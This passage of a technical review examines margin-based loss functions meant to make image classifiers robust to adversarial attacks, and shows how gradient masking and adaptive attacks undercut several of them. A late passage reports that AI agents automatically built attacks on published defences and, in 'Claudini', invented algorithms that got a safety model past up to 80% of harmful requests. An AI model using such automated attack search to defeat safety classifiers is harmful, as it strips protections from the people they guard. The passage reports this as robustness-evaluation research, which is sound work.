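With α = 1/10, the floor of the loss is nearly flat again, and Chen and colleagues noted that the region of lowest loss then includes wrong outputs. They advised against setting α too small or too close to 1, and used 1/3 for their robustness tests. Even at 1/3, the loss is slightly lower for the wrong output (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) than for the correct but lopsided output (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). GCE therefore isn't strictly a margin, since an output with a negative margin can have a lower loss than one with a positive margin.

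The guiding factor also changes which images matter most in training. The gradient of GCE with respect to the right class's logit equals the cross-entropy gradient, p_y − 1, multiplied by α · p_y^α · H(q)/log(K − 1). With α = 1/3 and equal probabilities on the wrong classes, this multiplier is 0.26 when the right class has a probability of 0.5, but 0.07 when it has a probability of 0.01. Images that the model gets badly wrong therefore count for relatively less than under cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues intended this, because they wanted training to even out the wrong classes more strongly as the model became more confident. The False Matching Loss for keypoints instead concentrates on the worst cases.

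The choice of α also affects accuracy on clean images. A ResNet-56 trained with cross-entropy misclassified 7.99% of CIFAR-10 images. GCE lowered this to 7.18% with α = 1/3 and 6.91% with α = 1/5, but raised it to 9.18% with α = 1/2. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, α = 1/2 raised the error from 31.9% to 40.59%.

### Why even rivals might help, and why they might not

The argument for both methods is that an attacker needs only one wrong class to overtake the right one. Chen and colleagues conjectured that evening out the wrong classes' probabilities makes it less likely that any of them is high enough to "challenge" the right class. Suppose a ten-class model gives the right class a probability of 0.5. If one wrong class has 0.4, the logit margin is 0.22. If all nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.5 equally, each has about 0.056 and the margin is 2.20.

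Some evidence suggests that attacks tend to push images into the strongest rival class. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) raised the perturbation budget in small steps and recorded which class the model predicted after each newly successful attack. On CIFAR-10, the model misclassified most of these images as the class it had ranked second for the clean image.

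But the loss constrains outputs at the training images, and the attacker chooses a different point nearby. The input margin depends on the logit margin and on how quickly the logit margin shrinks as the pixels change. For example, a logit margin of 2.2 that falls by 0.5 for each step on the 0–255 pixel scale would be gone within five steps, while a margin of 1.1 that falls by 0.1 per step would last for eleven. Neither complement entropy nor GCE includes a term for this rate. Li and colleagues added a constraint on the logits to their own loss for a related reason, which was that a large gap could still be easy to cross.

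Ordinary networks offer a test of the objection, because late in training their feature vectors and class weights often settle into a symmetrical arrangement called neural collapse, in which every class is equally far from every other. In its ideal form, all the wrong classes get equal scores, which is what complement entropy rewards. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and Tsilivis (2023) found that small adversarial attacks destroy the arrangement, and that attacked images "leap" from one class's corner to another's. They also found the arrangement in networks trained to resist attacks, where clean and attacked images formed matching arrangements. Equal scores for the wrong classes are therefore compatible with robustness, but they don't produce it.

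### Results without adversarial training

The original evidence for complement objective training came from FGSM, a one-step attack. With a perturbation of 0.1, FGSM made the normally trained ResNet-110 misclassify 62.23% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 52.72% for the network trained with both objectives.

This attack followed the sum of the gradients of the two objectives. Chen and colleagues suggested that the complement gradient may "push away" the cross-entropy gradient while the attacker builds the perturbation. If so, part of the improvement comes from a weaker attack, and an attacker could remove that part by leaving out the complement gradient.

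Their transfer test also shows a symptom of gradient masking. Perturbations crafted on the normally trained ResNet-110 raised the defended network's error to 54.96%, a higher error than the attack with full access to the defended network achieved. The same happened with all five architectures, and the largest gap was 6.41 points.

Chen and colleagues tested GCE on ResNet-56 against a wider set of attacks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.04, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This is about 10/255, slightly above the usual 8/255. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random starting point, and MIM is the momentum attack also known as MI-FGSM.

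| Attack | Steps | Cross-entropy | Complement objective training | GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 14.76% | 33.62% | 41.22% |
| BIM | 10 | 0.25% | 7.49% | 19.59% |
| MIM | 40 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.44% |
| PGD | 40 | 0.0% | not reported | 5.91% |
| C&W, no fixed budget | up to 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

GCE beats cross-entropy in every row, but its accuracy falls from 41.22% to 19.59% to 5.91% as the plain gradient attacks take more steps. BIM and PGD are nearly the same attack, so most of the drop from 19.59% to 5.91% probably comes from using 40 steps instead of 10. This suggests that GCE mainly makes adversarial examples slower to find.

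There is also no sign that the decline had stopped at 40 steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends doubling the number of steps until the attack stops improving, and says that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 typically take up to 100 or 1,000 steps to converge. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar decline when they attacked a defence built from an ensemble of networks. Tripling the step size cut its accuracy from 48% to 26%, and 250 steps brought it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different attack then reduced it to zero. GCE's true accuracy under attack is at most 5.91%, and probably lower.

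The even spread may itself explain the high one-step score. The cross-entropy gradient weights wrong classes by their probability, so when nine wrong classes are equally probable, an attack first moves towards their average rather than towards the class that is easiest to reach. After a few steps, one class becomes more probable than the others and the attack concentrates on it. One-step attacks would then fail more often even if no decision boundary had moved. Label smoothing, which also evens out the wrong classes, can misdirect gradient attacks too.

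The choice of loss may have made the attacks even weaker. Chen and colleagues defined the gradient attacks as increasing the training loss. If that loss was GCE itself in these tests, increasing it was a poor way to cause misclassification, because GCE can be higher for a correct prediction that spreads probability unevenly over the wrong classes than for an incorrect one that spreads it evenly.

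Other results in the same paper show more direct symptoms of gradient masking:

- Under MIM, accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changes when the budget grows from 0.12 to 0.2, going from 13.1% to 12.69%. PGD does more damage with a budget of only 0.04, so MIM must be getting stuck.
- At ε = 0.2, the one-step attack leaves 11.81% accuracy, which makes it slightly more effective than 40 steps of MIM.
- On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the C&W attack fails on 25.6% of images despite having no limit on the perturbation. With no limit, an attacker could replace a 3 with a 7, so a working attack should always succeed.

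The 0.8% score under C&W on CIFAR-10 means something different from the other scores in the table, because the attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. It measures how often the search failed and is little guide to how much the images had to change. The average size of the successful perturbations would have been more informative, because a defence that widened input margins would force the attacker to make larger changes.

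### Adding adversarial training

Chen and colleagues also used GCE in PGD adversarial training, but only in the outer part of the min–max problem. The attacker still perturbs each training image to maximise cross-entropy, and the trainer then updates the weights to minimise GCE on the perturbed images. They kept cross-entropy for the attack because, they said, PGD with this loss had been proved optimal among gradient-based attacks. That claim was too strong, since attacks on the logit margin often succeed where attacks on cross-entropy stall.

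Training attacks ran for 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, and test attacks ran for 40 steps on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST. Both kinds of model were attacked with PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training with cross-entropy | Adversarial training with GCE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.04 | 41.50% | 41.57% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.08 | 12.93% | 13.16% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 83.67% | 83.85% |

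The gains amount to 7 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at the smaller budget and 23 at the larger one. Chen and colleagues presented this as better robustness, but they reported no repeated runs or error bars. Across repeated runs of complement objective training, the clean error of ResNet-110 had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, larger than the 0.07-point gain at ε = 0.04. Accuracy under attack may vary more or less than clean error, but a difference this small can't be distinguished from chance.

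The result is stronger evidence against the idea than its size suggests. If spreading probability evenly over the wrong classes protected a model, the benefit should have been easiest to see in adversarially trained models, because they leave more probability for those classes. Instead, GCE's gain under PGD shrank from 5.91 points without adversarial training to a fraction of a point with it.

### Tests by other researchers

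No published work appears to evaluate GCE with AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. AutoAttack would be a suitable first test because two of its four attacks target one wrong class at a time, so they can't be drawn towards the average of all nine wrong classes. Some later work used complement entropy for purposes unrelated to security. *Learning with Hierarchical Complement Objective* (2019) adapts it to classes arranged in a hierarchy, and *Imbalanced Image Classification with Complement Cross Entropy* (2020) applies it to datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others.

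Li and colleagues came closest to an independent test of GCE when they compared it with their own loss, though they had no particular reason to get the best results from GCE. They copied their CIFAR-10 figures for GCE without adversarial training from the original paper, but they also reported figures for other datasets.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, GCE gave no clear protection. Accuracy after ten steps of PGD was 8.9% with GCE and 11.3% with cross-entropy at ε = 0.005, and 1.0% and 0.8% at ε = 0.015. Chen and colleagues had reported 9.52% on the same dataset with 40 steps and a budget of 0.04, which should have been a much harder test. The two teams used different networks, but the discrepancy is large for a loss meant to work with any model.

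GCE did better on CIFAR-100, with 9.1% against 0.4% for the cross-entropy model at ε = 0.015. But that cross-entropy model classified only 40.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 64.5% for the GCE model and about 68% for the cross-entropy baseline that Chen and colleagues had trained. A weak baseline may account for part of the gap.

Li and colleagues also combined GCE with a low-compute form of adversarial training that used one-step attacks. Under PGD at ε = 0.3, replacing cross-entropy with GCE raised accuracy on MNIST from 3.2% to 26.8% but lowered it on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, from 37.2% to 0.5%.

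## Fixed class centres and the attack that defeated them

Complement entropy and GCE reward an even spread of scores over the wrong classes, and the network learns the arrangement of the classes during training. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead sets the arrangement before training. It gives every class a fixed point, its centre, in the space of the network's feature vectors, and places the centres as far apart as possible. This produces the same symmetrical arrangement as neural collapse.

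### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

The network turns an image into a feature vector z, and training minimises

L_MMC = ½ ‖z − μ_y‖²

where μ_y is the centre of the right class and ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The loss replaces cross-entropy altogether. The centres never move, and the network's answer is the class whose centre is nearest to z.

Pang and colleagues gave all the centres the same length, 10, and spaced them so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. With three classes, the centres are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and with four, the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centres is −1/9, so every pair is √(2 · 100 · (1 + 1/9)) ≈ 14.9 apart. A feature vector at its own class's centre has to move about 7.5 towards another centre before the predicted class changes.

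Pang and colleagues justified this design with earlier work which found that robust training needs more data than ordinary training. New images are expensive, so they wanted to pack the feature vectors of the existing images closely together. Each image would then have enough neighbours from its own class for the network to learn reliable answers around it.

They argued that cross-entropy works against this. It depends only on differences between logits, so a network can keep lowering it by moving feature vectors further out, which spreads them thinly. In their approximation, the density around an image also depends on how many training images share both its class and its strongest rival class, which is about N/L² for N images and L classes, or 500 for CIFAR-10. Under the centre loss, the corresponding number is N/L, or 5,000, and the density rises steeply as the loss falls and the images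 move closer to their centre.

As with GCE, the argument is weakest where it moves from features back to pixels, because the loss does not limit how far a small change in the pixels can move the feature vector. If a change of 8/255 can move it 7.5 units, a dense cluster around the centre gives no protection. Tramèr and colleagues included this defence among the thirteen they examined. They thought that most of the theory had little to do with the defence itself, and attacked it without using the theory.

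### The robustness the designers measured

Pang and colleagues tested a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD, where any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. For adversarial training, they generated the images with ten steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
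| Centre loss, random centres | 92.3% | 18.4% | 11.6% |
| Centre loss | 92.7% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Adversarial training, centre loss | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

Without adversarial training, the centre loss appeared to protect a quarter of the images from attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Randomly placed centres gave most of that benefit. With adversarial training, the gain at the usual budget was 1.1 points, rising to 5.7 points when the training attacks targeted specific wrong classes.

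The evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. Pang and colleagues restarted PGD from several random points and found that 100 or 200 steps lowered accuracy no further than 50 did. They also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's responses to random changes in the input. Accuracy under untargeted SPSA fell from 57% to 37% as they raised the number of random samples per step from 128 to 8,192, but it stayed above the accuracy under PGD. Because SPSA was weaker than PGD, which computes gradients directly, they concluded that the robustness didn't come from gradient masking.

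One of the defence paper's own measurements gave a reason for doubt. The C&W attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, fooled the centre-loss network with changes whose average Euclidean length was 0.17. The average was 0.07 for the cross-entropy network and 0.68 for its adversarially trained counterpart. A change that shifts all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, about ten times the average that C&W needed. This suggests that the input margins were much closer to those of an undefended network than the PGD scores implied, though the comparison isn't conclusive, because a short change can still exceed 8/255 at a few pixels.

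### Logits of 0 and −200

Tramèr and colleagues began by looking at the logits. The largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which is far from normal for a classifier. The geometry explains these values. Two centres 14.9 apart have a squared distance of 222, so a network that uses the negative squared distance to each centre as its logits will output about 0 for the right class and −222 for the rest. (Tramèr and colleagues define the logits with the plain distance, but that would give about −15, so the network they ran probably used squares.)

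Softmax turns a logit gap of 200 into a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, for each wrong class. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the right class gets a probability of exactly 1. The gradient of cross-entropy is then zero for every logit, so PGD has no direction to follow.

Tramèr and colleagues later showed that such a network had an input margin below 0.031 (about 8/255) on almost every test image. Its outputs made it look extremely safe, with a logit margin of about 200 and a probability margin of 1.

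Their attack took two attempts:

1. They divided the logits by a large constant, which had been enough to break an earlier defence with similar logits, called distillation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to 18%. They found even this modest success worrying, because rescaling the logits changes none of the network's answers and shouldn't make it easier to attack.
2. They stopped using cross-entropy and attacked the distances directly. For each wrong class i, they used gradient descent to minimise ‖z − μ_i‖², and they counted the image as broken if the attack succeeded for any class. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

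The geometry also suggests why rescaling alone was not enough. Cross-entropy pushes the feature vector away from its own centre and towards an average of the wrong centres, weighted by their probabilities. If the nine wrong classes are about equally probable, that average lies directly opposite the right centre. The feature vector must move 10 units in that direction before the predicted class changes, compared with 7.5 on the direct route to a single wrong centre. The gradient of the distance loss with respect to the features points along the direct route from the first step and is already large at that step.

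The two teams give conflicting accounts of the original evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues say it used no adaptive attacks and relied on standard ones such as PGD on cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues report that they adapted PGD to attack the centre loss itself. The untargeted version increased the distance from the correct class centre.

That objective has its own flaw, because a feature vector can move away from its centre without approaching any other. If the vector doubles in length from 10 to 20 without changing direction, it ends up 10 units from its own centre and more than 23 from every other, so the image is still classified correctly. The targeted mode of their attack minimised the distance to a chosen wrong centre, as Tramèr and colleagues did, and left 26.6% of images correctly classified after 50 steps. If that mode tried only one target per image, Tramèr and colleagues' use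 of all nine could explain much of the remaining difference. They also list this defence among those for which the choice of optimisation method or its settings mattered.

They concluded that whenever a defence changes the training loss, "the loss function used to attack should always be studied carefully". This applies to every regulariser that acts on a margin, since each changes the training loss and may produce logits for which cross-entropy is a poor attack loss.

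Tramèr and colleagues don't state which variant of the defence they attacked. Their starting accuracy of 24% matches the 24.8% scored by the network without adversarial training, and is far below the 55.0% claimed for the centre loss combined with adversarial training. They found that some defences make adversarial training worse, but those were k-winners-take-all, a randomised preprocessing method called ME-Net, and asymmetrical adversarial training. Evidence on the centre loss with adversarial training has to come from other work.

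### AutoAttack on both variants

Croce and Hein tested both variants in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Judging by the claimed accuracy, the network without adversarial training was a larger one, ResNet-110. The last column shows the 2018 model that established PGD-based adversarial training.

| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Centre loss | Centre loss with adversarial training | 2018 model |
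|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.52% | 80.89% | 87.14% |
| Claimed by its designers | 31.4% | 55.0% | 47.04% |
| PGD variant on cross-entropy | 89.48% | 57.07% | 44.75% |
| PGD variant on logit ratio, nine targets | 0.00% | 43.50% | 44.28% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 35.82% | 49.73% | 53.10% |
| Full AutoAttack | 0.00% | 43.48% | 44.04% |

An improved form of PGD, run for 100 steps on cross-entropy, barely lowered the accuracy of the network that had no adversarial training. The same algorithm reduced that accuracy to zero when it targeted one wrong class at a time using the difference of logits ratio, a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. Tramèr and colleagues had left it as an exercise for readers to find out whether PGD on the logit margin would break the defence, and this result nearly settles the question.

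Adversarial training kept the combined defence from collapsing, but the centre loss still made the cross-entropy attack unreliable. The two PGD variants differ by 13.57 points against the combined defence and by 0.47 against the 2018 model. Square Attack also did better than the cross-entropy attack against both centre-loss networks, which is a standard symptom of gradient masking, but did worse against the 2018 model.

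The combination's 43.48% is slightly below the 2018 model's score, but the 2018 network has a different and wider architecture, so the gap doesn't prove that the centre loss did harm. A fair comparison would run AutoAttack on the ResNet-32 that Pang and colleagues trained adversarially with cross-entropy, which scored only 1.1 points below the combination under PGD. Until that is done, the evidence for the claimed gain comes from an attack that overestimated the combined network's accuracy by more than 11 points.

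### Hypersphere embedding

Several of the same researchers returned to softmax the following year. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, built their method into adversarial training from the start. It makes three changes to the last layer:

- It rescales every feature vector to length 1.
- It rescales every class's weight vector to length 1, so the logit for class i becomes cos θ_i, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
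- During training only, it subtracts a margin m from the cosine of the right class.

With a scale factor s, the training loss is

L = −log [ exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / (exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s cos θ_j)) ]

On CIFAR-10, the margin m is 0.2 and the scale s is 15. Subtracting the margin reduces a correct class's cosine of 0.7 to 0.5, so that class needs a larger lead over the others to reach the same loss. Researchers in face recognition had already used this kind of margin. The network learns the directions of the weight vectors, whereas the class centres were fixed. Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, no two scaled logits can differ by more than 30, which rules out a gap like the centre loss's 200.

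When the last layer has no bias term, the length of the feature vector doesn't affect which class is predicted, so an attack gains nothing by changing it. Pang and colleagues tested this on an ordinary network, where two steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 50.37%, or to 33.75% when the attack ignored feature length. The rescaling should therefore make the attacks used in training stronger, whereas the centre loss made a standard attack weaker.

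The benefit of hypersphere embedding was large under plain PGD but mostly vanished under stronger attacks. The table shows accuracy at ε = 0.031 without and with hypersphere embedding for three forms of adversarial training. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty for differences between the logits of clean and attacked images, and TRADES adds one for differences between their predicted probabilities. The last column gives accuracy under the most damaging attack that Pang and colleagues reported for each network.

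| Form of adversarial training | PGD, 500 steps | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.63% → 57.59% | 51.23% → 52.54% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 50.13% → 51.78% | 49.55% → 48.64% |
| TRADES | 54.84% → 60.75% | 53.58% → 53.50% |

The 52.54% for standard adversarial training comes from an adaptive attack that used the training loss, with its scale and margin, instead of plain cross-entropy. This attack, which follows the lesson from the centre loss, removed about five points of the apparent six-point gain. The scale probably matters because, without it, the cosines are so close together that the cross-entropy gradient is spread over all the wrong classes. Multiplying the cosines by 15 concentrates the gradient on the highest-scoring wrong class. Pang and colleagues report no such attack for the other two forms.

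The margin itself added little to standard adversarial training, which scored 53.97% under 20 steps of PGD. Rescaling the features and weights raised this to 58.95%, and the full method with the margin reached 59.36%. With TRADES, a suitable margin added about two points. All these scores are under plain PGD, which overstates the method's benefit, so the margin's true contribution is uncertain.

Pang and colleagues reported 53.16% accuracy under AutoAttack for their standard-size network and 53.74% for a deeper one. Ma and colleagues, who were mainly studying imbalanced gradients, another reason attacks fail, measured 51.09% for a model of this type. In the same comparison, TRADES scored 52.54% and adversarial training with early stopping, which ends training before the model overfits to its attacks, scored 52.34%. Hypersphere embedding has therefore remained robust under strong attacks,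 but most or all of that robustness seems to come from the adversarial training used with it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) proposes two further terms that act on the angles.

### Automating the adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The centre loss is a poor example for that claim, because AutoAttack, with no adjustment, reduced the defended model's accuracy under attack to zero. However, AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence, and researchers have since tried to automate tailoring attacks to each defence.

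Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, observed that experts design adaptive attacks mostly by recombining known parts. Their tool first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or replacing the gradients of layers that hinder the attack. It then searches over attack algorithms, settings and losses, including whether the loss uses logits or probabilities and whether the attack is targeted. It builds a sequence of attacks, adding at each step the one that does best on the images that have survived so far.

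The tool clearly beat AutoAttack on ten of 24 defences, finding 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples, and roughly matched or slightly beat it on the rest. Yao and colleagues claimed to have automated only part of the work and considered truly new attacks out of reach. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates a narrower task, choosing which existing attacks to combine.

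Agents built on language models can also read a defence's code and write an attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. An agent succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its value on clean images. The best agent on the exercises, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real implementations. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real implementations, breaking 21%.

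Most of the failures came before the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. It then built a working one-step attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. When a defence obscured its gradients, the agents never found the right fix, a step that Tramèr and colleagues thought needed an expert. The later published version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher success rates, with Claude Opus 4 breaking 30% of real defences and an ensemble of agents breaking 37%.

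The criterion for success is lenient. It would count the PGD attack in the original centre-loss paper as a break, though that attack only cut accuracy from 92.7% to 24.8% and a better one brought it below 0.5%. However, newer models have since surpassed those the agents used, so the percentages probably understate what current agents can do.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could run their own experiments also invented algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Against one safety model, their attacks succeeded on up to 80% of held-out harmful requests, compared with at most 50% for earlier algorithms. *Claudini* proposes such automated search as the minimum test for any new defence. The 2021 view that new attacks can't be automated is therefore out of date, though the result doesn't show how well agents would do against an image classifier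 with masked gradients.

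## Penalising the strongest wrong class during adversarial training

Hypersphere embedding subtracts the same margin from the right class's score, whichever wrong class is strongest. Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) penalises the strongest wrong class directly. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020), and researchers still routinely compare new forms of adversarial training with it.

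### Training images the model already gets wrong

Even an adversarially trained model misclassifies some of its unperturbed training images. Zou and colleagues pointed out that, strictly speaking, an adversarial example is defined only for an image that the model classifies correctly before perturbation. They wanted to know whether the misclassified images mattered.

They took an adversarially trained network and picked out two equal-sized groups of training images, one that the network misclassified without any attack and one that it classified correctly. They then repeated the training, leaving one group unperturbed each time. Final robustness fell sharply when the misclassified images were left unperturbed, but changed only slightly when the correctly classified ones were. For the misclassified images, a weaker training attack worked almost as well as a strong one, but the choice of loss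 made a large difference.

This is a good reason to treat misclassified images separately, but it doesn't establish how. Penalising the strongest wrong class is only one option.

### The MART loss

Write x for the clean image, x′ for the attacked one and r for the strongest rival on the attacked image. For each image, MART minimises

L = −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − p_r(x′)) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

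Boosted cross-entropy is the sum of ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image and the rival penalty. Zou and colleagues added the penalty because they thought attacked images were harder to classify than clean ones and so needed a stronger loss.

The third term compares the model's outputs on the two versions of the image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k p_k(x) log[p_k(x)/p_k(x′)], which is zero when the outputs are identical and grows as they separate. The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives misclassified images more weight. An image whose right class has probability 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one whose right class has probability 0.2 gets 0.8. The constant λ sets the strength of the whole term.

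Suppose the model outputs (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on the attacked one, with the right class listed first. The cross-entropy is 1.20 and the rival penalty is 0.92. The divergence is 0.093, so with λ = 6 and a weight of 0.5 (one minus the clean probability of the right class), the third term adds 0.28. The attack that produces x′ is optimised to raise only the cross-entropy.

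The third term has the most weight when the clean output is wrong, and it then trains the model to give the same wrong output under attack. Boosted cross-entropy has to pull the output towards the right class. Training can also shrink the third term by raising p_y(x), which lowers its weight. This is MART's only direct incentive for the model to classify clean images correctly.

### What the rival penalty adds

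The penalty can be written in terms of logits as

−log(1 − p_r) = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − log Σ_{j≠r} exp(z_j)

The penalty's derivative with respect to the rival's logit is p_r. For any other class k, including the right one, the derivative is −p_r · p_k/(1 − p_r). A training step therefore lowers the rival's logit in proportion to p_r and raises the other logits by the same total amount, divided in proportion to their classes' current probabilities.

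Cross-entropy also pushes the rival down by p_r, so the penalty always doubles that push. The penalty's effect on the right class varies much more. The table covers four outputs of a ten-class model.

| Right class, rival, other eight combined | Upward push on right class from cross-entropy | Added by the penalty | Penalty's upward push on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
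| 0.60, 0.044, 0.356 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.01, 0.90, 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The penalty helps the right class most when the rival is its only serious competitor. In that case 1 − p_r equals p_y, so the penalty is a second copy of the cross-entropy. When the nine wrong classes are equally probable, it adds almost nothing. The penalty therefore partly reweights the training images, giving up to double weight to those with a single dominant rival.

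On badly misclassified images, the penalty mostly raises the scores of the wrong classes other than the strongest. Once the strongest wrong class has a probability above 0.5, this effect outweighs the downward push from cross-entropy, so boosted cross-entropy raises the scores of all the other wrong classes. An attacker who can't reach the strongest wrong class might then find another one easier to reach than before.

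The premise that the strongest wrong class is the main danger has support. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) found that attacks most often make the model predict the wrong class it ranked highest on the clean image. Li and colleagues had seen the same pattern on CIFAR-10. But Tack and colleagues treated the identity of that class as useful information about the image, rather than suppressing the class. They trained the network to give similar outputs when two differently cropped or recoloured copies of an image are attacked separately, which raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 55.18% to 56.38%.

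### MART and TRADES under stronger attacks

In the MART paper's ablation, replacing boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy made MART less robust. The ablation measured robustness with PGD because AutoAttack did not yet exist, and later tests show that the choice of attack matters.

Three teams have compared MART with TRADES and plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Ma and colleagues downloaded or retrained published models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, trained the three methods as baselines for their own methods. Each cell gives accuracy under 100-step PGD, then under AutoAttack.

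| Team and network | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, WideResNet | 55.80% → 52.34% | 54.98% → 52.54% | 55.84% → 50.94% |
| Zhang and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 53.75% → 50.13% | 54.80% → 51.92% | 55.49% → 50.85% |
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10 | 49.43% → 48.46% | 54.88% → 53.40% | 55.61% → 51.40% |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 48.91% → 44.90% | 52.66% → 48.10% | 53.50% → 48.40% |

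MART has the highest accuracy under PGD in every row. Under AutoAttack it falls behind TRADES by 1.07 to 2.00 points on all three wide networks and leads by 0.30 points on ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues trained each model five times, and the standard deviations on ResNet-18 were 0.14 points for MART and 0.26 for TRADES, so that lead could be chance, but the two-point deficit on their wide network is too large to be chance. MART also has the lowest accuracy on clean images in all four comparisons.

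In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, TRADES scores 49.51% under their C&W attack, which is lower than its AutoAttack score. The discrepancy is unexplained. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so either it missed many adversarial examples on that network or the two attacks ran under different conditions.

MART still classifies around half the test images correctly under every attack, so any gradient masking is far less severe than with the centre loss, whose accuracy fell to zero. But PGD scores overstate MART's robustness by more than four points, a larger gap than for either alternative. For a wide network, anyone choosing among the three methods by PGD score would have picked the wrong one.

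Ma and colleagues ran other attacks that help show where the gap arises. Switching PGD from cross-entropy to the logit margin made no difference, and MART scored 56.09%. Attacking the same margin for one wrong class at a time lowered the score to 51.00%, almost the AutoAttack figure. Their margin decomposition attack, which handles the two terms of the margin separately, lowered it to 51.50% without choosing targets. Moving from the untargeted to the targeted margin attack lowered the score by 5.09 points for MART, 3.38 for plain adversarial training and 2.46 for TRADES.

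So the class that is easiest to reach is often not the one that an ordinary attack heads for, and this is truer of MART than of the others. A penalty that suppresses the leading rival and lifts the rest would be expected to produce this pattern. It is only a possible explanation, though. The targeted attacks also used many more steps per image, and MART differs from TRADES in other respects. TRADES minimises

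−log p_y(x) + λ · max over x′ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Apart from the missing rival penalty, there are three differences:

- TRADES applies cross-entropy to the clean image, and MART applies it to the attacked one.
- TRADES gives the divergence the same weight for every image, while MART scales it by 1 − p_y(x).
- The training attack in TRADES raises the divergence, while the one in MART raises cross-entropy.

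Any of these could account for the reversal, and the first is also a plausible reason for the difference in clean accuracy. The comparison therefore shows that MART as a whole is no better than TRADES on wide networks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rival penalty, which could help, hurt or do nothing.

### How much depends on the baseline

How MART compares with plain adversarial training depends heavily on who trained the plain model. Under AutoAttack, MART leads by about three points in Wang and colleagues' tests and by 0.72 points in Zhang and colleagues' test, but it trails by 1.40 points in the test by Ma and colleagues, whose plain model used early stopping.

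Early stopping matters because robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines. For a ResNet-18 given plain adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues report 50.95% accuracy under 20-step PGD for the best version and 46.39% for the final one. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the gap is more than nine points. Early stopping can therefore improve robust accuracy more than any regulariser in this section.

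Data augmentation has a similar effect. Tack and colleagues' baseline, ordinary adversarial training with a richer set of random crops, flips and colour changes, scored 55.18%. MART scored 53.50% on a similar network in tests by Wang and colleagues. The two teams' set-ups differ, but the comparison shows that a modest gain can easily come from something other than the loss.

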